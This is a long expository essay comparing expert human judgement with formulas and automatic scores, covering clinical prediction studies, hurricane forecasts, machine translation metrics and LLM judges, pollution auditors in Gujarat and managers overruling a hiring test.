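If inconsistency is the problem, a formula that copies an expert's usual weights might beat the expert. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested this with 29 clinical psychologists, who read the personality test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the test's 11 scales that best reproduced that person's ratings. He did not use the patients' real diagnoses to set the weights, so the model reflected only how the psychologist used the scales.

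The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model reached 0.31. Goldberg explained the gap with an equation for the expert's accuracy:

accuracy = G × E × S + C × √(1 − E²) × √(1 − S²)

E measures how well the best weighted sum of the scales predicts the diagnosis. S measures how well a weighted sum reproduces the expert's ratings, so it falls when the expert is inconsistent. G measures how closely the expert's weighted sum agrees with the best one, and C measures any insight that a weighted sum leaves out. The model applies its weights with perfect consistency, so its S is 1, the second term is zero, and its accuracy is G × E.

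For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, E was 0.46, S was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The model therefore scores 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. For the psychologist, multiplying by 0.77 reduces this to 0.24, and the second term adds back about 0.05, which gives Goldberg's 0.28 apart from rounding. These psychologists did see something real that the model missed, but they lost more, about 0.07, by straying from their own usual weights.

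The gain from modelling was small, and in one of the seven patient groups the psychologists clearly beat their models. Averaging the judgements of all 29 psychologists, which also cancels noise, did better still, at 0.35. But a simple formula that added three of the scales and subtracted two others reached 0.44, above the best psychologist's 0.39.

In one published study, experts seemed to beat models of their own judgement. Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers to pick out which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers got 74% right on average, while the models got 72%. Goldberg then rescaled the financial ratios, some of which had a few extreme values, and rebuilt the models. Of the rebuilt models, 72% beat the officers they copied. The dispute shows how much a formula's accuracy can depend on the person who prepares its inputs.

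### Equal weights

A formula can beat expert judgement even without the best weights. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) looked at 111 graduate students in psychology at the University of Oregon, whom the faculty had rated some years after admission. The admissions committee's original ratings correlated 0.19 with these later ratings. A formula with fitted weights for test score, college grades and the selectivity of the student's college reached 0.38 on students who had not been used to fit it. Putting the three measures on a common scale and adding them reached 0.48.

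The committee's figure comes from only 23 of the students, because the committee kept changing its rating scale, so the exact margin by which it lost means little. The comparison between the two formulas is more instructive. Fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the sample, which equal weights do not, and Dawes says fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases for every predictor before they outperform equal weights on new cases.

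Dawes once applied the idea to marriage, after a doctor asked whether a formula could predict how well he and his wife got along. Dawes proposed subtracting how often a couple fought from how often they had sex. In data on 42 couples, all 12 unhappy couples fought more often than they had sex, but only two of the 30 happy couples did.

Meijer and colleagues warn that when one predictor is strong and the others are weak but overlap with it, weighting them all equally can give a worse prediction than using the strong one alone. Across the 136 studies, formulas with fitted weights did somewhat better than plain sums. Choosing measures that point in the right direction matters most, and Dawes is clear that people do this.

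### A contest scored by averages

Recht thinks the result should surprise nobody, because the scoring nearly guarantees it. Suppose forecasters give each prisoner a probability of breaking parole, and pay a penalty equal to the squared distance between that probability and what happens, counted as 1 if he breaks parole and 0 if he does not. Group together the prisoners whose records are identical. If a share q of a group breaks parole and the forecaster gives everyone in it the probability p, the average penalty for that group is:

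q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p²

This is smallest when p equals q, so the best forecast is the group's past rate, if that rate holds. If 30 of 100 prisoners with identical records break parole, a table that gives them all 30% has an average penalty of 0.21. An expert who can't tell which prisoners are more likely to break parole, but gives half of them 10% and the other half 50%, has an average penalty of 0.25.

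The expert can still win this game, which Recht calls rigged. If 25 of the 30 violators are in the half that the expert rated at 50%, his penalty falls to 0.17. Recht's proof rules out that kind of insight by assuming that everyone with the same record must get the same forecast. In most of the studies, experts could use extra facts, but they still seldom won. Averages do hide another of Recht's concerns, that a person on trial or in hospital has more at stake in their own case than in the hit rate.

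### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best-known objection. Suppose an equation gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the movies on Friday, but the researcher then learns that the professor has broken his leg and is in a hip cast. Anyone would overrule the equation. Each such fact is too rare for a formula to include, but there are many kinds, so together they might affect a lot of cases.

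Grove and Meehl answer that experts cannot usually be right when they depart from the formula. If an expert and a formula each predict 100 yes-or-no outcomes and agree on 80, they score the same on those 80, and exactly one of them is right on each of the other 20. An expert who was right on more than ten of the 20 would be more accurate overall, but experts seldom are.

Grove and Meehl acknowledge that experts may be right in some identifiable cases even if they lose overall. Suppose four of the 20 disagreements involve a real broken leg, and the expert is right about all four. The other 16 come from inconsistent weighing, and the expert is right about four of those. The expert still loses, by 8 to 12. But somebody who followed the formula and overruled it only for the four broken legs would get 16 of the 20 right. Grove and Meehl therefore advise experts to overrule a formula only on very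 clear grounds. Anyone can check for a cast, and its effect on an evening out is not in dispute. Neither is true of a parole board's feeling that a prisoner has changed, or of a manager's hunch when he overrides a hiring test.

In 1996 they knew of no study that had separated experts' justified exceptions to a formula ("broken legs") from inconsistency. There is some reason to doubt that experts would override a formula only rarely. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004, since updated), a research notebook, reports that formulas outperform even experts who have seen the formula's answer, apparently because the experts trust themselves too much.

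### Who gathers the facts

Rules also depend on people to supply their inputs. In a 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia, most of the 30 items on the scale were psychiatrists' impressions, including whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. The scale correctly predicted 90% of the full recoveries and 85% of the patients who did not improve, compared with 52% and 49% for the psychiatric staff. The staff also judged how the treatment had turned out, which probably made their predictions look more accurate than they were.

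The objection is correct, but it limits the claim without refuting it, since experts can record useful facts and still combine them badly, as Einhorn's pathologists did. Dawes argued that experts' special skill is knowing what to look for. He noted that a chess grandmaster considers no more moves than a lesser expert, but knows which ones to look at. An employer who took the research seriously would keep skilled interviewers, have them rate specific qualities, and use a formula to add up the ratings. This arrangement may be hard to keep up. Recht warns that people who defer too often to formulas lose their expertise, and then there would be nobody to supply good ratings.

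### How good are the old studies?

Many of the studies are decades old and some are tiny, but their known faults tend to favour the experts, who usually had more information and sometimes helped to judge the outcome. Several of the researchers, including Meehl, had wanted the experts to outperform the rules.

It is less clear whether the studies resemble ordinary practice. The notebook suggests that experts may not know which features they rely on, so a test built on the features they name could be unfair. It contrasts these results with research on "simple heuristics", which finds that people judge well when problems come in a familiar form. Its author cannot reconcile the two. Predicting an outcome is also only part of deciding what to do. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) objects that better predictions of illness do not by themselves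 show that doctors should have to follow treatment guidelines.

Formulas can also lose accuracy as they age. Kuncel and colleagues reply that managers' jobs have changed little over the decades, and that a sum of scores still works when the right weights change moderately. Recht is less confident, because technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems to keep them accurate, while some medical risk scores go unchanged for decades after they have stopped working well. Grove and Meehl recommend periodic checks, and add that a changing world will mislead experts too.

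### Hurricanes in 2026

Several of these doubts don't apply to weather forecasting, because the outcome can be measured within days. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center produce official forecasts by refining the output of a range of computer models. Google DeepMind's model learned from decades of weather records. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist in Florida, compared its forecasts with the official ones for the year up to 6 September in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths better than the official forecast, by as much as 30% at five days. The two were about equally accurate on storm strength, where an older method that blends several models and corrects their biases beat both.

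The model's lead had been narrower in the Atlantic in 2025. The Hurricane Center's review that year found that the model "slightly outperformed" the center's own track forecasts 12 to 72 hours ahead, according to the Insurance Institute's *The hurricane AI saw coming* (2026).

Part of the gap in 2026 is deliberate. Forecasters avoid large swings from one forecast to the next because officials plan evacuations around the forecasts, and the Center accepts some loss of accuracy in exchange. For Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had the smallest average error on the storm's path, but its forecasts jumped around while the official one moved steadily east. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center who compiled the figures, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. Average error does not measure steadiness, so it understates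 the skill of forecasters who value it.

South Florida Sun Sentinel (2026) reports that the AI model and most of its rivals also rely on the European weather centre's estimate of the current state of the atmosphere as their starting point. The centre's own AI model predicted storms' paths well in 2025, but its forecasts of their strength were worse than the historical average. In August 2026 its developers introduced a correction that cut the error to a third when they tested it on the 2025 storms.

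In most of the studies that made the case for rules, nobody was trying to fool the rule. Most of the people studied in Meehl's tradition had little chance to respond to the rule at all. Burgess's parolees could not change their age or past offences to suit a tally that he made afterwards, and Dawes wrote his formula after the students he studied had entered graduate school. But applicants who know how a selection system works adapt to it, even without cheating. Kuncel and colleagues cite a study in which people who knew their chances of admission mostly avoided law schools for which they were under- or overqualified, which changed the pool that each school had to judge.

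## When an automatic score is more accurate than a panel of raters

Burgess could check his tally against what the parolees later did, and the Hurricane Center can check its forecasts against the storm. Nobody can check a translation or a summary that way, because its quality depends largely on what competent readers think of it. Researchers therefore have people rate each system's output and average the ratings. An automatic score can sometimes be more accurate than this average, even though human ratings are the standard for judging both. A panel supplies only a sample of the ratings that people could have given, and a small sample can favour the wrong system. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, worked out when a metric is the safer guide for natural language generation (NLG), the production of text by machines.

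### The arithmetic of picking a winner

Suppose a company must choose between two translation systems, A and B. Wei and Jia define a system's true quality as the average score it would get from an unlimited number of human judgements. The true gap, δ, is A's true quality minus B's.

A panel estimates the gap by subtracting B's average rating from A's. Wei and Jia treat this estimate as noisy but unbiased, so over many repetitions it would average out to δ. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of σ, and each system gets n of them, the standard error of the panel's estimate (its typical distance from δ) is:

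σ × √(2/n)

A metric estimates the gap by subtracting B's score from A's. It can easily score thousands of sentences, so its estimate hardly changes from one test to the next. But the estimate converges to a value δₘ, which may differ from δ in size or even in sign.

The company mainly wants to know which system is better, so an estimate fails if it has the wrong sign. If A is really better, and the estimates follow a bell curve, the chances of picking B are:

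panel: Φ(−δ / (σ√(2/n)))

metric: Φ(−δₘ / s)

Here s is the metric's standard error, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. More ratings push the panel's chance of error towards zero, but more text, which makes s smaller, helps only if δₘ has the right sign.

For example, suppose two systems truly differ by 1 point on a 100-point scale, and single ratings have a standard deviation of 25. With 600 ratings per system, the standard error of the panel's measured difference is 25 × √(2/600), or 1.44 points, which is larger than the true difference.

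| Judge | Average estimate of the gap | Standard error | Chance of picking the wrong winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel, 600 ratings per system | 1 | 1.44 | 24% |
| Panel, 10,000 ratings per system | 1 | 0.35 | 0.2% |
| Metric that understates the gap | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2% |
| Metric that reverses the gap | −0.5 | 0.3 | 95% |

The metric that reads 0.6 is biased, since it misses 40% of the gap, but it picks the better system much more often than the panel of 600 does. The panel would need about 5,000 ratings per system to match it. The metric that reads −0.5 is just as consistent, but it nearly always picks the worse system, and scoring more text would bring its error rate closer to 100%.

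The company can't tell from the scores alone which of these metrics it has. A metric may also rank some pairs correctly and reverse others. If all the pairs were as close as this one, the metric would be more accurate than the panel of 600 as long as it reversed fewer than about 24% of them. It would be less accurate than the panel of 10,000 even if it reversed none. If the true gap were 5 points, the panel of 600 would be wrong less than once in a thousand times, so the metric's steadiness would give it very little advantage.

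### Translation and summarisation

Wei and Jia applied this reasoning to the annual competition run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). They compared 1,324 pairs drawn from 261 systems that had translated into English between 2016 and 2019. Crowdworkers and researchers had rated the translations from 0 to 100. Single ratings had a standard deviation of 28 to 30, slightly higher than in the example.

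Wei and Jia estimated how often each method picked the wrong winner by treating the existing ratings as the whole population and drawing new samples from them 10,000 times. The full WMT panels, with roughly 1,300 to 5,600 ratings per system, were wrong on about 4.7% of pairs of systems. BLEU, which counts the short phrases a translation shares with a human reference translation, would have been wrong on 12.7% even with unlimited text to score. BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meanings of the words, would have been wrong on 8.6%. That made BERTScore as accurate as a panel with about 600 ratings per system, so it was more accurate than smaller panels but less accurate than the full ones.

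Better raters would have narrowed the metric's advantage but not removed it. Wei and Jia imagined a "perfect annotator" who gives every translation exactly the average score that people would give it. This annotator would still need 300 judgements per system to match BERTScore, because a system's quality varies from sentence to sentence and a small sample may be unrepresentative. The perfect annotator would need at least 10,000 judgements to detect a one-point gap with statistical significance. The top five Chinese-to-English systems of 2019 were less than three points apart, so an affordable panel was unlikely to rank them all correctly.

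BERTScore found a statistically significant difference in more than half of the pairs where the human ratings did not. Wei and Jia consider this an advantage, especially for researchers testing whether small changes to a system helped. But significance only shows that a score is consistent. The metric that gives −0.5 in the example would also soon find a significant difference, but it would favour the wrong system.

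In summarisation, the metrics' bias was much larger. Wei and Jia used expert ratings of 100 summaries from each of 17 systems, which gave 136 pairs of systems to compare. Even with unlimited text, the five metrics they tested would have picked the worse system in 29% to 38% of pairs, compared with 50% for a coin toss. BERTScore, the best of the translation metrics, was wrong on 34%. No metric came close to the experts' accuracy, no matter how few expert judgements Wei and Jia used.

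A metric's record on one task is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work on another. Even within summarisation, *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, a review by Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025), found conflicting results. One study reported that ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, was the weakest version of the ROUGE metric on news summaries. Another, using a different dataset, found that it was the version that agreed best with people.

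These figures describe metrics from 2020 and earlier, but newer metrics can be just as steady and still be biased. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) tested GEMBA, which asks a large language model for a score, on WMT data. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true gap between two systems 95% of the time, but GEMBA's very narrow intervals contained it only about 30% of the time. GEMBA may still have picked the right winner more often than that, because an interval can miss the size of a gap and still favour the better system. Even so, its narrow intervals shouldn't be read as a sign of accuracy. Gao and colleagues would rather use metrics to get more information from a small human sample than to replace it.

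### Ranking people and metrics together

By the early 2020s, the best translation metrics were language models fine-tuned on human ratings. In *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) ranked these metrics alongside human raters. They used seven WMT-style test sets from 2020 to 2024 that had several sets of human ratings. They took one set of ratings as the reference and scored the metrics and the other human raters on how well they agreed with it. They excluded anyone who had contributed to the reference from the human raters being scored.

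The reference scores always came from a method called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). An experienced rater marks each error in a translation and its severity, and a formula converts these marks into a score, usually with 5 penalty points for a major error and 1 for a minor one. Einhorn's study of biopsy slides similarly used a formula to combine people's observations. Other human raters competing with the metrics used quicker methods, such as giving each translation a single number.

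The table shows how well each competitor's ranking of the translation systems matched the yardstick's, on a scale where 100 is perfect.

| Test set | Highest-scoring metric | People using MQM | People using other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, 2020 | BLEURT-0.2: 86.8 | 96.5, 90.4 | 95.6, 85.9, 84.6 |
| English to German, 2022 | MetricX-23-QE: 94.9 | 94.5, 92.6 | 66.6 |
| English to German, 2023 | GEMBA-MQM: 94.5 | 93.5, 93.2, 88.9 | 91.2, 90.4, 89.1 |
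| English to Spanish, 2024 | CometKiwi-XXL: 86.1 | none | 80.1 |

In 2020 the best human competitors were clearly ahead of the metrics. In 2022 the top metric was statistically level with both sets of MQM raters, and in 2024 two metrics were significantly ahead of the only human competitor. People did even worse at ranking different translations of the same sentence, but Proietti and colleagues suspect that their scoring method favours metrics on this task, because it suits scores that can take any value and people tend to use whole numbers.

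Proietti and colleagues did not conclude that metrics had reached human parity. One reason is that the tests may have been too easy. A metric that scores only a translation's fluency, not its correctness, ranked level with the human competitor of 2024. The translation systems may have been so good that they differed in little besides fluency, and a metric that can rank such systems might still miss a wrong number or a mistaken word sense.

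Some of the human ratings also looked poor. On the 2023 English-to-German set, most of the human competitors were statistically tied with BLEU, which few people in the field still consider a good measure of translation quality. These estimates are rough because only 145 passages in that set had ratings from every competitor.

The hardest problem is that a metric may rank high because it agrees with particular raters. Suppose the raters whose scores serve as the reference are strict about punctuation. A metric that is equally strict will score higher than an equally careful person who isn't. Proietti and colleagues point to a metric that reached exceptionally high agreement with the reference raters after its developers tuned it to match them. The ranking can't show whether such a metric evaluates translations better or only matches those raters more closely.

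WMT's organisers still treat human ratings as decisive. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), including Proietti and Perrella, published a ranking based on metrics but said that the official one would use human evaluation, "which is more reliable". They warned that their metrics might favour systems that generate several translations and use an automatic score to choose among them.

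### LLM judges against experts

An LLM judge is a large language model used to score or compare pieces of work. It needs no training on past ratings and can handle a new task from written instructions, so people now use LLM judges well beyond translation.

A biased judge can still compare models accurately if its bias affects them all about equally. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had nine language models answer 400 trivia questions and asked other models to mark the answers right or wrong. The task was simple enough that human markers agreed with their majority verdict 98.5% of the time. The best LLM judges at the time agreed with people less well than that, and their marks for a model could be 5 percentage points off. A crude rule that accepted an answer only if it contained the reference answer word for word agreed with people much less often than the best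 LLM judges did. Yet it put the nine models in almost exactly the human order, with a rank correlation of 0.99. The rule was too strict with every model by a similar amount, so its errors largely cancelled out when Thakur and colleagues compared models.

Nitay Calderon and colleagues proposed a standard way to decide whether a model can replace a human annotator in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026), which uses the test, describes the steps. At least three people label the same items. The researcher sets aside each person in turn and counts how often the model's label is at least as close as that person's to the remaining people's labels. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators. Because model labels are cheap, the test also gives the model an allowance, typically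 0.15 when the people are skilled, so a model can pass while being somewhat worse than the people it replaces.

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) tested two of Google's smaller Gemini models against graduate students in language processing on judging descriptions of what individual neurons in a language model do. Both models passed. On one version of the task, the model averaged 0.89 and the students 0.81. On the other, the scores were almost equal, so on average neither model needed the test's head start. However, each version used only 50 items. *AltRA-Test* (2026) introduced a related test that replaces one member of a human panel with the model and checks whether the panel's agreement falls. Models passed in about half of the real-world cases, depending mainly on the task.

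An LLM judge can agree with experts about as well as they agree with each other and still make different mistakes. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) studied how chatbots respond when users contradict them. Experts and an LLM judge sorted the replies into categories, including what became of the chatbot's original claim, which had four possible answers. On that question, using a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two experts scored 0.54 with each other, and the judge scored 0.52 with an expert. But on the replies where both experts gave the same answer, presumably the clearer ones, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time. When the four answers were reduced to whether the chatbot kept or dropped its claim, the judge matched them 85.2% of the time.

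In the broadest recent comparison in translation, *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) of Apple tested four models on 44 combinations of language pair and type of text. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the four, agreed with the human raters significantly better than the raters agreed with each other in 8 combinations, and significantly worse in 20. The other three did worse than people in 23 to 32 combinations. Google and others have since released much stronger models, so these counts may be out of date.

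One failure in the Apple study is a clear case of bias. The systems were supposed to translate into Egyptian Arabic, but about 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language. The instructions said to give such translations zero. Human raters almost always did, while all four models gave them high scores because they were accurate in other respects. Averaging the four models' scores would not have removed this bias. In any comparison between a system that wrote Egyptian Arabic and one that did not, it would have helped the one that did not.

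Other automatic scores also go wrong on unusual material. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), which tested translations of Galen, a physician who wrote in ancient Greek, human evaluators scored two disastrous passages 56.7 points below the rest. The score from COMET, a widely used trained metric, fell by only 4.8%. In *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026), three leading metrics tended to reverse the human ranking of methods for translating Russian memes into English. Both are small, specialised tests, but they show how a metric can do well on news articles and fail badly on material unlike its training data.

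Automatic measures do better than human raters when the property has a precise definition. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026) used simple measures of how closely a translation follows the wording and grammar of the original. The researchers reviewed cases where human annotators had disagreed and found that the measures consistently fitted the definition of a literal translation. They judged the measures "likely superior" to people at applying that definition consistently, though they based this on the review rather than a separate blind test.

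LLM judges can also be biased by the order in which they see the options, which a careful user can detect without human ratings. In *TransEvalnia*, Sproat, Zhao and Jones (2025) found that their judge's scores correlated well with those of professional translators, but its choice of the better translation could depend on which one it saw first. Scoring each translation separately removed the problem but made the judge's rankings less accurate overall. Mixing the comments on the competing translations point by point before asking for a verdict worked better.

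### Fewer human checks

Automatic scores appeal to researchers largely because they save time. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026) cites a study of clinical text in which an LLM judge took 96% less time than human experts. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) studied 3,334 papers on text generation from four leading conferences. The share of papers that used human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025, while the share that used LLM judges rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025.

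After controlling for year, task and conference, papers that used an LLM judge were 28% more likely to also report human evaluation, so the data don't show researchers simply replacing people with models. The larger concern is that only 37.4% of the papers that used an LLM judge compared its verdicts with human ones. Another 179 papers had both kinds of verdict but did not compare them, although about three-quarters of these had measured at least one property with both the LLM and human raters.

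Where researchers did compare LLM judges with people, agreement depended on what the judges were asked to rate. Yang and colleagues collected figures by hand from 70 papers and found that LLM judges agreed fairly well with people on overall quality, but the typical correlation on fluency and coherence was about 0.4 or lower. Checking a judge on overall quality therefore does not show that it can measure coherence.

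### What "better than humans" can mean

Many of these studies test whether a judge agrees with a person more closely than a second person does. Suppose each rating is an item's true quality plus a random error, the errors of different raters are unrelated, and error varies as much as true quality does. Two raters' scores will correlate at 0.5. Even a flawless judge would correlate at only 0.71 with any one rater, because that rater's random errors are unpredictable.

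Now take an LLM judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.6 with a rater's. It agrees with people more than they agree with each other. If its errors are unrelated to theirs, its correlation with true quality is 0.6 / 0.71, or 0.85. The average of k raters has a correlation with true quality of:

√(k / (k + 1))

This gives 0.71 for one rater, 0.82 for two and 0.91 for five. The judge is better than one or two raters but worse than a panel of five, just as BERTScore was better than some panels and worse than others. A claim that a metric is "better than humans" is incomplete without the number of raters.

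The calculation fails if the judge shares the raters' biases. If both prefer long answers, their agreement will rise with no gain in accuracy. Wei and Jia's analysis has the same weakness because it defines true quality as the average human rating, so any bias the raters share counts as correct. Wei and Jia acknowledge that this standard can change. At WMT in 2016, asking people about grammar ranked the systems differently from asking whether the translation kept the meaning.

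Low agreement among human raters also makes them easier to beat. In the Apple study, three of the four models beat human agreement on translations between two languages other than English, largely because the human raters agreed so little on these. Almaghout and colleagues warn against treating such a result as grounds for replacing people. Raters may also disagree because a sentence supports two readings. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), in which people labelled sentences that express an evaluation, reports that the researchers could not always tell which words an annotator had responded to. It questions whether each sentence has a single correct label.

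The choice of which people to compare can also change the result. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an LLM judge and six people decided whether chatbot replies broke particular rules. The judge's agreement with the people was 0.71, close to their average agreement with each other, but higher than one pair's 0.63 and much lower than another pair's 0.93. Yang and colleagues' own study used language models to check whether the papers had used an LLM judge. The models matched the human answer 95% of the time, while two human readers matched each other 89% of the time. But a third person had settled the human answer whenever the two readers disagreed, which made it a less noisy standard than a single reader's answer.

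More careful human judges can settle some disagreements between metrics and raters. At WMT in 2020, most metrics disagreed with the human raters about which of two systems was better, and when people evaluated the pair again, the new result favoured the metrics. Wei and Jia also cite a 2021 study by Markus Freitag and colleagues in which metrics agreed with professional linguists more closely than crowdworkers did. If the linguists are right, those metrics were more accurate than the crowdworkers, but the comparison doesn't show whether they were more accurate than the linguists.

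An answer that doesn't depend on the raters is a much better standard. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) concerns whether two database entries describe the same thing, and its dataset records which pairs match. The averaged scores of two human annotators were right on 91.3% of the pairs, recognising every true match but accepting 17.3% of the false ones. The scores of three LLM judges had correlations of 0.86 to 0.92 with the human average, and Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest. Because the human average was wrong on about one pair in eleven, a judge that got those pairs right would have had a lower correlation.

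## How incentives distort human judgement

Many human judges have something to gain from one answer over another, unlike the clinicians in Meehl's tradition and the annotators who matched database entries. An auditor hopes the client will hire him again, a shopper may have taken money for a five-star review, and a rater who earns a fixed sum per task would like to finish quickly.

Errors caused by incentives are easy to confuse with noise or honest bias. Suppose an inspector reads the pollution gauge on a factory chimney. If his readings scatter around the true value, they are noisy. If he always reads low because he unknowingly stands at a bad angle, he has an honest bias, and telling him where to stand will fix it. If he writes down a low figure because the factory pays him, he may already know the right figure, so training won't help. Only this last error should shrink if someone else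 pays him and nothing else changes.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran almost exactly that test in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water, and reported the figures to the plant and the state regulator.

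Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported, even though a firm could lose its certificate for filing inaccurate reports and could not audit the same plant for more than three years running.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system with four changes:

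- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

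Towards the end, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. This let Duflo and colleagues compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, but independent readings were above the limit at 59% of the plants. Most of the auditors' figures were between 75% and 100% of the limit, where they would attract little attention.

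| Share of particle readings just below the limit | Auditors | Independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Auditors also reported fewer very low readings than the checks found, so their reports made some clean plants look dirtier than they were. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a figure just below the limit was cheaper than measuring. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings under the old system falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%.

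Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit under the new one. Its staff and their training were presumably much the same in both jobs, so honest bias is a poor explanation. Paying auditors enough to cover the work may explain part of the change, but Duflo and colleagues doubt that a higher fee would have achieved much without the checks, since auditors could have kept the extra money.

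The plants also polluted less under the new system. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system. The fall was mostly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report. The average effect also depends on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

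Because the four changes were introduced together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, for example, lenient auditors would still win business, even with occasional checks. They estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and, much more tentatively, that the benefit of cleaner air and water was $7,300. They followed the reform for only two years, and they warn that the checkers might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

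Gujarat's auditors were supposed to take standard measurements at each plant and compare them with a fixed limit, so the audit was already close to a metric. It failed because people with an interest in the result supplied the numbers. The reform kept human auditors but changed who paid them, and it also judged them by a simple metric, the gap between two readings.

### Managers who overruled a hiring test

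An employer pays its recruiters to find good workers, but a recruiter may also favour people he likes or trust his own instincts too much. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for low-skilled service jobs. The researchers could not name the job, but compared it to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their skills, personality and likely behaviour at work, and a formula rated them green, yellow or red. Recruiters saw the ratings but could hire anyone they preferred.

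The main measure of quality was how long workers stayed. Among jobs that had ended, the median length was only 99 days, and new workers spent their first weeks in paid training, so early departures were expensive. The firms introduced the test at different times in different places, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare workers hired with and without it. Those hired with the test stayed about 25% longer.

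They then looked at managers who overruled the test. Suppose a manager has three green and two yellow applicants for two jobs, and hires one of each. She has chosen a yellow applicant over two greens who were not hired, which counts as two violations of the test's ranking. Hiring both yellows would have made six violations, the most possible, so her exception rate is 2/6, or 33%. The average exception rate across nearly 3,700 groups of applicants was 22%.

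A high exception rate is not a fault in itself, because an interview may reveal something that the questionnaire missed. Hoffman and colleagues represent a manager's preference for an applicant as:

U = (1 − k) × a + k × b

A manager may judge applicants by their value to the firm and also by other things that attract her. If she gives those other things no weight, she overrules the hiring test only when she has seen evidence that an applicant is better than the rating suggests. If all managers were like that, those who made more exceptions should have hired better people. A manager who gives the other things a lot of weight also makes many exceptions, but her exceptions make the hires worse.

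The data fit the second pattern. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, a one standard deviation higher exception rate went with hires who stayed 6% to 7% less time. A firm whose managers made few exceptions (the 10th percentile) would have kept its workers about 15% longer than one whose managers made many (the 90th percentile).

Hoffman and colleagues checked in two ways whether managers might still have had useful information that the test didn't capture. First, they looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over but who were hired in a later month. If the exceptions reflected private knowledge, the people hired first should have stayed longer. Instead, passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. Passed-over greens also stayed 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but that estimate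 is too imprecise to count for much. Second, they looked at output per hour, in case managers were knowingly choosing people who would leave sooner but work faster. They had this measure for some workers at six firms and found no sign that exceptions raised output.

These checks partly provide the comparison that Grove and Meehl found missing in 1996, between justified exceptions to a formula and mere inconsistency. They don't settle the question, because the firms did not randomly assign managers to follow or overrule the test, and the researchers could not see job offers. A manager who hired a yellow applicant because every green applicant had turned her down would appear to have ignored the test. The result held when the researchers looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely.

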